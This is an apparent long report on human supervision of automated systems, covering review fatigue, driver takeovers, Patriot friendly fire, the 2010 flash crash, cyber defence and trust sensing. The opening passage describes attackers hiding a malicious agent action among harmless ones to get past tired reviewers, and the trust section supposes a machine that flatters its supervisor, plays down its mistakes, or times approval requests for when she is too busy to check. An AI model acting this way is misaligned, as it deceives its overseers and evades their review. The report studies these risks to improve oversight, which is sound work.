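An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In one simulation, the reviewer tired after 25 reviews. When the software sent her 88% of routine actions, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When it sent her 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to have any chance.

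He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. A company could also follow Zoox's example and pause its agents whenever the queue grows longer than reviewers can clear, though it would lose some of the extra output it bought the agents to produce.

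## What can a person do when a machine acts before they can respond?

A supervisor can't pause a missile, or a car drifting out of its lane, the way a company can pause its AI agents when reviewers fall behind. She can help only if she can respond in the seconds she has.

### A time budget

To intervene, a supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and then the machine takes some time to respond. She succeeds only if

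*notice* + *understand* + *decide* + *act* + *system delay* < *T*,

where *T* is the time left until nobody can prevent or undo the harm. *T* usually runs out before the harm happens. A car that is too close to stop hasn't hit anything yet, but its driver's time is already up.

If a driver needs 3 seconds to start braking, a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) covers 90 metres before it begins to slow. If it then slows by 7 metres a second every second, it needs another 64 metres to stop, so the driver needs the first sign of trouble at least 154 metres from the obstacle. If the sign comes at 120 metres, she has only 30 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 22 metres a second.

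A car can do this calculation itself. The system in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* subtracts a safety distance from the distance to the hazard and divides the result by the car's speed. With the figures above, that gives (154 − 64)/30, or 3 seconds. If the driver needs more time than this to react, take the controls and steady the car, the system strengthens its warning and starts to brake or steer by itself.

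Designers can waste the budget too. Uber's one-second delay before braking used up about 20 metres of road in Tempe.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, including some of simpler systems that the driver has to watch. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

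Some studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what makes a difference:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning only | −1.41 seconds |

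The second and fourth comparisons come from five or fewer studies each.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, so the averages partly reflect how long people chose to take. Drivers may be slower on the road than in this research, because almost all the studies used simulators and most had each person take over several times. A real driver might go months before her first request to take over.

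Designing for the average driver would be unsafe in any case. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, point out that a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest to respond. They also argue against giving everyone a very long warning, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm or become less alert.

A driver can take over quickly and still not be in full control. Researchers often measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combines two simulator experiments in which steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle, and drivers' heart rates took longer. In *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014),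 drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds before they could hold a steady position in the lane. In another study that Gruden and colleagues cite, about a quarter of drivers were still straying from their lane more than five minutes later. The estimates vary widely, partly because each study measured something different. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 300 metres in ten seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds.

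Data from real roads show the same lag on a smaller scale. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 cases in which a driver took over from an assistance system while closing on the vehicle in front. In 78.5% of them, the car came within fewer seconds of a collision in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Switching the automation off therefore doesn't immediately get the driver out of danger. This doesn't show that taking over was a mistake, since the gap might have shrunk further if the driver had done nothing.

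Some cars request a takeover too late for the driver to respond. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane, which is shorter than the fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection. A handover suits events that the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway a couple of kilometres ahead, but the car needs to be able to stay safe without the driver when something sudden happens.

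### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A US Army crew had a minute to decide whether to fire and still shot down a friendly aircraft. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the computer of a Patriot air defence battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identification equipment, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

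A minute gave the battery crew enough time to press a button or leave it alone, but they lacked the means to understand what they were looking at. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its own crew didn't know about. The battery crew didn't have a full picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had also trained them to engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about spotting false alarms.

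British investigators concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew could not have known that, and waiting would have been a terrible choice if the Tornado had really been a missile. US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

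*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes how commanders tried to prevent another shooting after the first. They put the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired once it was ready. In this second shooting, the interceptor used its own seeker to find a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

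Friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot wrongly shot at two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but those two were among only eleven targets. The board said that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but recommended more operator control. An Army briefing had already advised running the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

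After the second shooting, Patriot crews could fire only with the Air Force's specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this added human control in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before approval does. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all. The Tornado case offers some hope, since better information and a short wait might have prevented the shootdown. There is much less hope with ballistic missiles. One might let the machine fire on its own at ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else, but this relies on the machine to tell them apart, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track.

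### The market crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, programs can trade thousands of times before a person has read one price. In September 2010, the two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report reconstructing what happened on the afternoon of 6 May that year.

At 2:32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

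At 2:45:28, as the price fell steeply, the exchange's software automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. No person could have analysed the market in five seconds, but the halt interrupted the chain of sales and gave buyers a chance to return.

Automatic stops worsened the crash in the shares of individual companies. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could assess the risk. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but so many firms paused or withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers left and sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the pre-crash level, but an investor who had sold at 50% below that level was left with the loss.

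People still disagree about how much that one large sale mattered. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader over deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders.

### A machine that waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose track of their height or pass out when a hard turn drains blood from their brain. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning and may need 20 seconds or more to recover. A diving jet can cover several kilometres in that time.

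The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and keeps calculating the last moment at which a recovery would work. If the pilot hasn't acted by then, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and gives control back, though the pilot can override it.

The system intervenes late by design, because fighter pilots often need to fly low and would switch off a system that kept pulling them away from the ground. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing crashes.

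By July 2019, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven F-16s, and later counts are higher. These claims are more believable because the system acts so late. If it stepped in earlier, the pilot might still have recovered without it. However, these counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

Ho, Lyons and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for a study published in 2017. The pilots generally trusted the system, largely because they knew it had saved lives, but they kept a healthy scepticism about it. The researchers also found that a display warning of an imminent pull-up could change how pilots flew. One danger is that pilots start using such a display to judge how low they can fly.

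The system's problem is easier than Patriot's. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pilots almost never intend to fly into it. An unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds of flying, while an unnecessary missile launch can kill somebody.

### Moving judgement to where there is time for it

A person who can't judge an action as it happens may be able to judge it beforehand or afterward. There are five common ways to arrange this.

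| Method | When the person judges | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Before the machine starts | The machine must pass up good actions outside the limits | Nobody thought of the limit that mattered |
| Automatic stop | When choosing what triggers it | False alarms interrupt useful work | Stopping is itself dangerous |
| Deliberate delay | During the wait | Every action takes longer | The person learns nothing new, or the chance to act passes |
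| Reversible action | Before the action becomes final | Someone has to keep copies or hold the result back | Part of the harm is permanent |
| Review afterwards | After the result is known | The first victims get no help, and reviews can pile up | People draw the wrong lesson |

The selling program of May 2010 limited the wrong quantity. A minimum price would have stopped it soon after prices began to fall. Patriot's classification rules were also a kind of limit, which people had set in peacetime without the particular enemy in mind.

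Engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice, but it is safe only if the machine knows enough about its surroundings to choose the right way to stop, and that knowledge may be what has failed. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then made it pull over to the side of the road, a standard safety manoeuvre, and the car dragged her about six metres because she was trapped underneath.

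A delay helps if something useful happens during it. Thirty more seconds might have saved the Tornado because it was about to change its path. A delay also needs a clear ending. In April 2003, the launchers on standby were waiting for a human decision, and an officer gave the order that ended the wait without realising he had made that decision.

Reversible actions are the easiest to supervise, because a person can correct them at any time before the undo period ends. For example, an AI agent told to clear out old files could move them to a folder that the company empties after 30 days. If the accounts department notices in the second week that a file is gone, someone can restore it. Noticing only when the quarterly report is due would be too late, so the undo period has to be longer than people usually take to notice a loss. This approach doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such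 as leaking a password or firing a missile.

Review afterwards is the weakest protection in any single case, but it is how the other four protections improve. It can also mislead. The standby rule was a quick response to the Tornado shooting, and it created the conditions for the next shooting ten days later. A team that changes a safeguard after an accident should test whether the change fixes the original mistake and whether it could introduce new ones.

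### Cyber defence

Defenders of computer networks risk both of Patriot's errors many times a day. Software that waits for a person's approval may let an attack spread, but software that acts alone may cut off people who are doing their jobs.

*The Need for Trusted Autonomy in Military Cyber Security* (Dowse, 2018) reports that the Australian defence department's procedures for resolving network problems took hours, if not days. If a malicious program doubled the number of infected computers every ten minutes, one infected computer would become 64 after an hour and 4,096 after two, so an approval that took two hours would do little to contain the spread.

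Automatic action has the opposite problem. The department detected about 50,000 suspicious events in 2015, of which 580 turned out to be security incidents. If software had disconnected a user after every event, it would have wrongly disconnected someone about 135 times a day.

The choice between acting at once and waiting for approval follows a rule similar to the earlier one for delegating. If *H* is the extra harm an attack does while the defenders wait, and *C* is the harm of wrongly cutting off a legitimate user, acting at once is better on average when the probability that the attack is real exceeds *C*/(*H* + *C*). If waiting does 50 units of harm and wrongly disconnecting a laptop does 1, software should act when that probability exceeds about 2%. If the machine is instead a server that troops depend on, and wrongly disconnecting it does 200 units of harm, the threshold rises to 80%.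 The same software could therefore disconnect laptops by itself but wait for a person's approval before disconnecting the server.

An attacker who knows the thresholds could make a legitimate user look suspicious, so that the defence itself causes the damage. This is another reason to keep automatic responses reversible, for example by isolating a computer for half an hour instead of wiping it.

Local decisions can also cause trouble elsewhere. Dowse notes that a breach in one part of a network can spread through all of it, so defenders have to weigh the risk to one mission against the risk to the whole organisation. This takes time, and Dowse wanted software to speed it up with recommendations based on knowledge of the network, the threat and the work at stake. He considered taking people out of the loop altogether a possible long-term goal, but judged in 2018 that the trust this would require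 was not achievable.

### When should a person take control back?

The danger from an AI agent may build up over an afternoon rather than arrive in seconds. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that treats each mistake as a warning of more to come. The paper describes a real session in which a coding agent tried to open a file in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that part of the project's setup was missing.

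The model gives mistakes a rate that jumps after each one and then fades:

current rate = baseline + what remains of the effect of each past mistake.

As an invented example, suppose the baseline rate is 0.5 mistakes an hour and each mistake raises it by 3 an hour, an increase that halves every ten minutes. The rate is 3.5 just after a first mistake and falls to 2 after ten minutes. A second mistake at that point raises it to 5. A supervisor who looks only at the current state of the work would miss the higher rate, because a project that has just had a run of errors can look as good as one that hasn't.

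At any time, either the agent works alone or a person directs it and decides how much to check. Checking weakens the effect of past mistakes. The model weighs progress against penalties for running the project, checking, instability and switching modes, and a learning program searches for the best policy. In simulations, the policy it found scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout. The person's share of the time depended heavily on how strongly one mistake led to others. In runs that started with the agent in control, that share was 0.9% when the effect was at half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal.

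These percentages describe a simulated project with assumed costs, so they aren't suitable as staffing targets. The more useful, qualitative result is that after a cluster of mistakes, it can help to keep checking even when the work looks fine again, and to hand control back only after a period without further mistakes.

Yan and colleagues found that the history of mistakes improved predictions of later ones in two sets of logs from real agents, which supports one part of the model. However, one of the tests covered only 52 mistakes, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Mistakes would also cluster if some stretches of work were harder than others. If so, checking earlier mistakes would prevent fewer later ones.

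Other assumptions matter more for safety:

- The supervisor learns of every mistake as it happens. Yan and colleagues accept that delays would let mistakes accumulate and could make steady supervision more valuable.
- She chooses how urgently to take over, but not the exact moment. At a rate of six takeovers an hour, the average wait is ten minutes, and about one time in seven she would still be waiting after 20. The model therefore excludes emergency stops.
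- Each switch has a fee, but the person works at full quality as soon as she takes over. Drivers don't, and a programmer who inherits an agent's half-finished work probably won't either.

### Who should have the final say?

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who wrote an influential set of principles for aircraft automation in the 1990s, argued that pilots must stay in command because they bear the responsibility for the flight. The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki disagreed. He analysed the decision to abandon a take-off after an engine failure, which a crew may have to make within a second or two, and concluded that whether the person or the machine has the final say should depend on the situation and the time left.

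Aircraft makers have split in a similar way. In normal operation, an Airbus prevents the pilot from exceeding certain limits, however hard he pulls on the stick, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots exceed such limits by applying extra force.

Inagaki's position better fits the time available. If a person needs three seconds to respond and has one, giving her the final say in effect leaves the outcome to chance. But a machine isn't better placed to decide just because it is faster. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor on each plane wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The pilots could not work out what was happening quickly enough to save the aircraft, and all 346 people on board died.

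Part of the dispute comes from treating two questions about final authority as one. The first is who acts if the person does nothing, and the second is who prevails if the person and the machine disagree. On the F-16, the machine acts if the pilot does nothing, but the pilot can override it. This protects a pilot who has passed out, and also one who can see that the map is wrong. It gives less protection when a conscious pilot is badly mistaken, like the one on flight 447 who kept raising the nose of a stalled aircraft.

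In that case, a designer has to compare how often people's overrides prevent harm with how often they cause it. The result may differ between machines, and between a two-second decision and a two-minute one on the same machine. If the law requires that a person be able to stop the machine, the designer can't remove the override, but she can still choose what the machine does when nobody uses it.

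## Can a machine sense its supervisor's state and adapt to it?

The F-16's ground-collision system takes control based on where the aircraft is heading, without information about whether the pilot has passed out or is looking the wrong way. Adaptive automation, which redivides work between person and machine during a task, can also use information about the person. For example, a machine might take over a task when its supervisor is overloaded and give it back when she has too little to do.

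According to Abbass and colleagues' history, researchers wanted an alternative to fully automating a task and leaving someone to watch for failures. Rouse's early design tracked how well the person was performing and what she seemed to be trying to do. The machine would compare the task's demands with an estimate of her spare capacity. Byrne and Parasuraman later proposed adding physiological measurements to improve that estimate. This approach may give a person a task that the machine would do as well or better, because doing it keeps her workload at a good level.

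Augmented cognition is a later form that connects the person to the machine through sensors on the body and head. One common sensor is the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

### From a heartbeat to a change of task

Suppose a supervisor oversees four seabed vehicles. Sensors record her heart rate and eye movements, and a model estimates her workload from them. If the estimate is too high, the system lets two vehicles plan their own routes. It then checks whether her workload has fallen and whether she is still catching problems, and updates its model of her. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* (2026) describes the same cycle in medical devices that respond to signals from the body.

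*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the supervisor within a band of "proper" workload, because people who have too little to do lose attention and awareness. A band can also stop tasks from passing back and forth every minute, which could happen if the system took work away above a single threshold and gave it back below the same one. The system could instead take over when workload reaches 8 out of 10, for example, and hand tasks back only when it falls to 5.

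A system that adapts to its supervisor's state can easily misjudge whether the change helped. Her heart may slow because the system has relieved her or because she has stopped paying attention, so the system also needs to measure her performance to tell which. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) points out that taking a task away also relieves her less than it seems to, because she still has to monitor it.

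### What should trigger a change?

Abbass and colleagues list three kinds of trigger. The examples and weaknesses here are illustrations.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event in the task | Two vehicles report faults at once | An expert may cope easily |
| A model of how people perform | People usually miss more after 40 minutes of watching | This person may be unusual |
| Measured performance or physiology | Her responses slow down and her heart rate rises | The cause may be coffee, or a fright |

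Parasuraman and colleagues argued in the 1990s that a robust system needs a mixture of measurements, events and models. The measurements allow for differences between people, while events and models put the measurements in context. For example, a fast heartbeat is better evidence of overload if two vehicles have just reported faults.

### Ten minutes of manual work

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested two of these triggers as a remedy for complacency. The setup resembled the group's earlier flight simulations. Over three half-hour sessions, people steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines.

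One group got the engine task back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of how well they had performed. In another group, people got it back only if they had been monitoring the automation poorly. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

Everyone was poor at catching failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups caught significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was doing the task again.

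The first group's result weakens the case for sensors, because a timetable was enough to produce an improvement. Complacency builds up fairly predictably, so a designer can schedule a remedy for it. Sensors are more useful against overload, which can occur at any time.

*Closed-loop cognitive state control* reports that using physiological signals to trigger help has improved performance in supervising uncrewed vehicles and in realistic air traffic control. But the extra help might have improved performance whenever it came. To show that the sensing matters, an experiment has to compare help timed by the sensors with the same amount of help at other times. A model for this is a 2024 trial of brain implants for Parkinson's disease, described in the same paper, in which adjusting the stimulation to the patient's brain signals added a benefit beyond that of the stimulation itself.

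### How accurate are the estimates?

Several experiments have estimated pilots' workload from EEG in simulators. According to *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* (2026), one with ten pilots reached 86% accuracy in distinguishing low, normal and high workload, and another with seven pilots reached 75% for four mental states. A third reached 82.6% on pilots whose data had not been used to train the model, which is the harder and more useful test.

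Combining sensors can improve accuracy. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025) describes a study of construction work in which EEG alone was 72% accurate, pulse and skin sensors 60%, and all of them together 86%. However, EEG systems may need recalibrating too often for everyday use, according to the review.

Trust is harder to estimate, partly because researchers can usually check their estimates only against what people say about their own trust. Three studies from 2025 show how far researchers have got.

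In *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (Richardson, Kintz and colleagues, 2025), ten people looked after a simulated spacecraft's air supply with an automated adviser that was sometimes wrong. The researchers recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye measurements, and participants filled in questionnaires after each of 15 short trials. To test the models on new people, the researchers fitted them to nine participants and predicted the tenth's answers, repeating this for each person.

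The predictions had a Q² of 0.58 for trust, 0.46 for workload and 0.74 for situation awareness. Q² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The trust score of 0.58 means the typical error was about 35% smaller than from guessing the average.

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used all ten people's data to choose which measurements went into the models. When they tested their procedure on random numbers, it still appeared to explain about 15% of the variation. That is far below the 67% for the real trust model, but it shows how easily chance patterns can appear with so many measurements and so few people. The high score for situation awareness also calls for caution because participants rated their own awareness, a weakness that Endsley's freeze-and-question method avoids.

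Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, collected far more data per person. Twelve people reviewed a machine's reports of troop movements over four sessions and rated their trust every 45 seconds, giving 2,304 ratings. The models combined EEG and other body signals with button clicks and background questionnaires. Their Q² was 0.64 on held-out trials, but those trials came from the same twelve people. Some participants had consistently high or low trust, so part of the score may come from identifying the person.

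In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) built separate EEG models to predict trust for each of ten students who watched a robot arm place blocks. Models based on how activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together usually did better than models based on signal strength. Both kinds of model did worst for the students whose reported trust changed fastest and most, for whom a live estimate would be most useful.

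| Study | People | Signals | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson and colleagues | 10 | Heart, breathing, skin, eyes | Partly |
| Rindfuss and colleagues | 12 | The same, plus brain signals, clicks and background | No |
| Bales and colleagues | 10 | EEG | No |

Some researchers prefer not to attach sensors to people. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues estimated those three states from what people did as they worked. Richardson and colleagues report that models of this kind depended on background information about each person.

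Even a perfect measurement of trust would not show whether the trust was calibrated to the machine's reliability. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (2024) therefore aims to detect over-trust and under-trust from eye movements, which also requires knowing how reliable the machine is.

### Why half the alarms can be wrong

A detector with an accuracy of 80% or 90% may not be good enough to act on when overload is rare. If a supervisor is overloaded 10% of the time, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate.

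Suppose a supervisor is overloaded in 100 of 1,000 checks, and a detector catches 80% of overload but raises a false alarm in 10% of the checks when the supervisor is not overloaded. The detector catches 80 of the 100 cases of overload and raises 90 false alarms in the other 900 checks, so only 80 of its 170 alarms, or 47%, are right. The table shows how this share changes if the detector still catches 80% of overload.

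| Share of time overloaded | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% |
| 10% | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 40% | 10% | 84% |

Frequent checks make false alarms more noticeable. *One size does not fit all* (2025) estimated workload from as little as 12 seconds of data. A detector that made a new estimate every 12 seconds would make 300 an hour, including about 27 false alarms. Waiting for two alarms in a row would remove many of these if the errors were independent, but they often won't be. For example, a person whose heart is racing because of a cold will set off the alarm repeatedly.

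The last row of the table shows why combining triggers is useful. If supervisors are overloaded 40% of the time when two vehicles have faults, 84% of the same detector's alarms during those periods are correct. However, a system that acts only during those periods will miss overload at other times, such as when a supervisor is ill.

### When the machine takes over by mistake

In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) considers what happens if an aircraft takes control because it infers that the pilot is overloaded. An abrupt takeover could surprise the pilot, threaten her professional identity and make her less willing to rely on the system afterwards. These consequences are plausible, but Midwood offers a research framework and did not test them in an experiment.

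A false alarm could cause the overload it reported. A pilot who was coping well now has to work out what the aircraft is doing and why. If the surprise raises her heart rate, the detector may count this as further evidence of overload. If she then switches the system off for good, it can't help her when she really is overloaded.

Her objection also raises the question of who should have control. Normally a pilot who disagrees with a machine can override it. But if the machine took over because it classified her as unfit to decide, her override may look like further evidence of confusion. A confused pilot and a clear-headed one who has been misclassified may both insist that they are fine. The pilot and the machine can't settle this in the cockpit, so somebody has to set the rules for who has control beforehand.

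Midwood proposes using one program to estimate the pilot's state and another to act on that estimate. The first, a "digital twin" of the pilot, would estimate her state and how uncertain that estimate was, but could not control anything. The second would combine the estimate with information about the aircraft and the mission, and could act only within limits agreed in advance. The pilot could still override it, except in certain emergencies authorised beforehand, because always asking for her confirmation would be useless if she had lost consciousness.

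The machine's response should also depend on the strength of the evidence. Midwood suggests monitoring when the evidence is weak, simplifying the display or postponing minor tasks when it is moderate, and recommending a transfer of tasks or entering an authorised safety mode only when it is strong and the consequences are severe.

The earlier rule for cyber defence gives a reason for this. The machine should act only if the probability that the supervisor is overloaded exceeds *C*/(*H* + *C*), where *H* is now the harm that acting prevents if she is overloaded and *C* is the harm it does if she isn't. If hiding minor messages prevents 4 units of harm and wrongly hiding them does 1, the threshold is 20%. If taking the controls prevents 6 and wrongly taking them does 9, the threshold is 60%. An alarm that is right 47% of the time therefore justifies hiding minor messages but not taking the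 controls.

Letting people overrule how the machine divides the work may preserve most of the benefit of adaptive automation. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (2013) tested a simulated robot arm that adjusted its own level of automation by default but let operators override it, and this hybrid improved performance. Taylor, Garcia and colleagues showed people photos and videos of driving situations and found that participants preferred to allocate the tasks themselves. Neither result shows what to do when the person may be impaired.

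### Who else sees the data?

A sensor that detects overload may also reveal illness, poor sleep or distress. Midwood notes that military pilots may already avoid health care because they fear losing their flying status. If a bad reading in the cockpit could ground them, they would have a reason to avoid the sensors too. Richardson and colleagues cite a study in which construction workers were less willing to accept wearable devices because they worried about sharing personal data with managers.

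Some of the data may be unnecessary. When Richardson and colleagues removed background questionnaires and tests of alertness from their models, the models explained at most 4 percentage points less of the variation. Leaving out this data protects privacy only partly, because the models still need recordings of the person's heart and eyes. Privacy also conflicts with accuracy, since Midwood expects models fitted to an individual's history to work better than general thresholds.

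In their 2016 review, Abbass and colleagues place privacy second, after reliability, in their sequence of trust factors, and count any use of data outside the agreed terms as a breach. But they also want machines to judge how much to trust people by checking their identity, estimating their intentions and assessing their trustworthiness in each situation. A system built to help a tired supervisor could therefore end up rating her, and her employer might want the ratings when choosing whom to promote.

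Midwood recommends collecting as little data as possible, stating who may see it and for how long, and keeping it apart from medical and personnel records. Pilots should also be able to contest what a system infers about them. That may be difficult in practice, because Rindfuss and colleagues' models used about 320 measurements on average, and a supervisor could hardly contest each one. She would have a better chance if the employer had to support any claim about her fitness with evidence from her work.

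### Correcting trust or manipulating it?

A machine that can estimate trust can also try to change it. Richardson and colleagues suggest that such a machine could explain its advice when the supervisor's trust is too low. In 2015, Abbass and colleagues made the stronger proposal that machines should act to correct undeserved distrust.

They define influence as an action that has an effect on another party's attitude or behaviour. They chose "effect" over "change" because influence can also keep a belief as it is. A vehicle that leaves a sonar fault out of its report influences its supervisor, even though her trust does not change.

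Influence of this kind isn't always bad. Abbass and colleagues describe experiments by Dzindolet's group in which people stopped rejecting an aid that outperformed them once they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own. The feedback corrected a mistaken belief by giving people better evidence.

Manipulation raises or lowers trust without making it more accurate. A machine can manipulate its supervisor without lying, since the clearest sonar images in the earlier example were all genuine. It can also do so without anyone having bad intentions. If developers trained a machine to maximise its supervisor's measured trust, it might learn to flatter her or play down its mistakes. A machine trained to win approvals could, if it also sensed her workload, learn to ask for them when she was too busy to check.

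An experiment could distinguish correction from manipulation by giving the same kind of message to supervisors of a good machine and a poor one. In a hypothetical example, every supervisor initially expects their vehicle to succeed 75% of the time.

| Vehicle's real success rate | Estimate after seeing its full record | Estimate after a reassuring message |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 88% |
| 60% | 65% | 88% |

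If we consider only the good vehicle, the reassuring message looks slightly better than the record. Its flaw is that it raises trust in the poor vehicle just as much. Villavicencio and colleagues' highlighted words similarly raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, though nobody meant to manipulate anyone.

Another test is whether the method would still work if the supervisor knew about it. A record of past searches is still useful to her once the designer explains why the vehicle displays it, but a request timed to arrive when she is distracted would stop working if she knew about the timing.

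A designer who wants a machine to manage its supervisor's trust should therefore reward it for narrowing the gap between the performance she expects and its actual performance. The machine would then have to lower her trust when she expected too much and raise it when she expected too little. The measure of actual performance has to come from outside the machine, because a machine that overestimates its performance would unintentionally mislead a supervisor whose estimate was right.

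## How can a machine that keeps changing be shown to deserve trust?

People can measure a machine's performance from the outside by testing it before use or by tracking how it performs in use. Either way, the evidence is about the machine as it was when tested or observed, and the developer may have changed the software by the time anyone has collected enough evidence.

### Verification and validation

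Verification means checking that engineers built a machine to its specification, and validation means checking that the machine does what people need. Suppose the specification requires the seabed vehicle to turn back when its battery reaches 30%. A test in a tank can verify that it does. Validation checks whether 30% is enough to get it home against a strong current. If it isn't, the vehicle can pass every verification test and still be lost.

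Engineers have traditionally tried to show that a machine deserves trust mostly before its release. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, argue that the main safety standards are implicitly written for a closed environment, whereas autonomous systems meet situations nobody imagined during design. ISO 26262, a standard for the electronics in road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctions, and a companion standard covers hazards from an inadequate design that works as intended. Putzer and Wozniak found neither sufficient for machines that respond to constantly changing surroundings, and ISO 26262 did not cover how to use AI safely.

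A single round of testing goes out of date when a machine learns from experience or its developer updates it. It can also go out of date when the machine stays the same but its surroundings change, such as when a road crew moves some cones.

Putzer and Wozniak propose a structured development process that produces an assurance case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough. A good assurance case shows what each claim depends on, so engineers can see which claims an update has undermined, though it doesn't keep old evidence valid for longer.

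### Three million clean tasks

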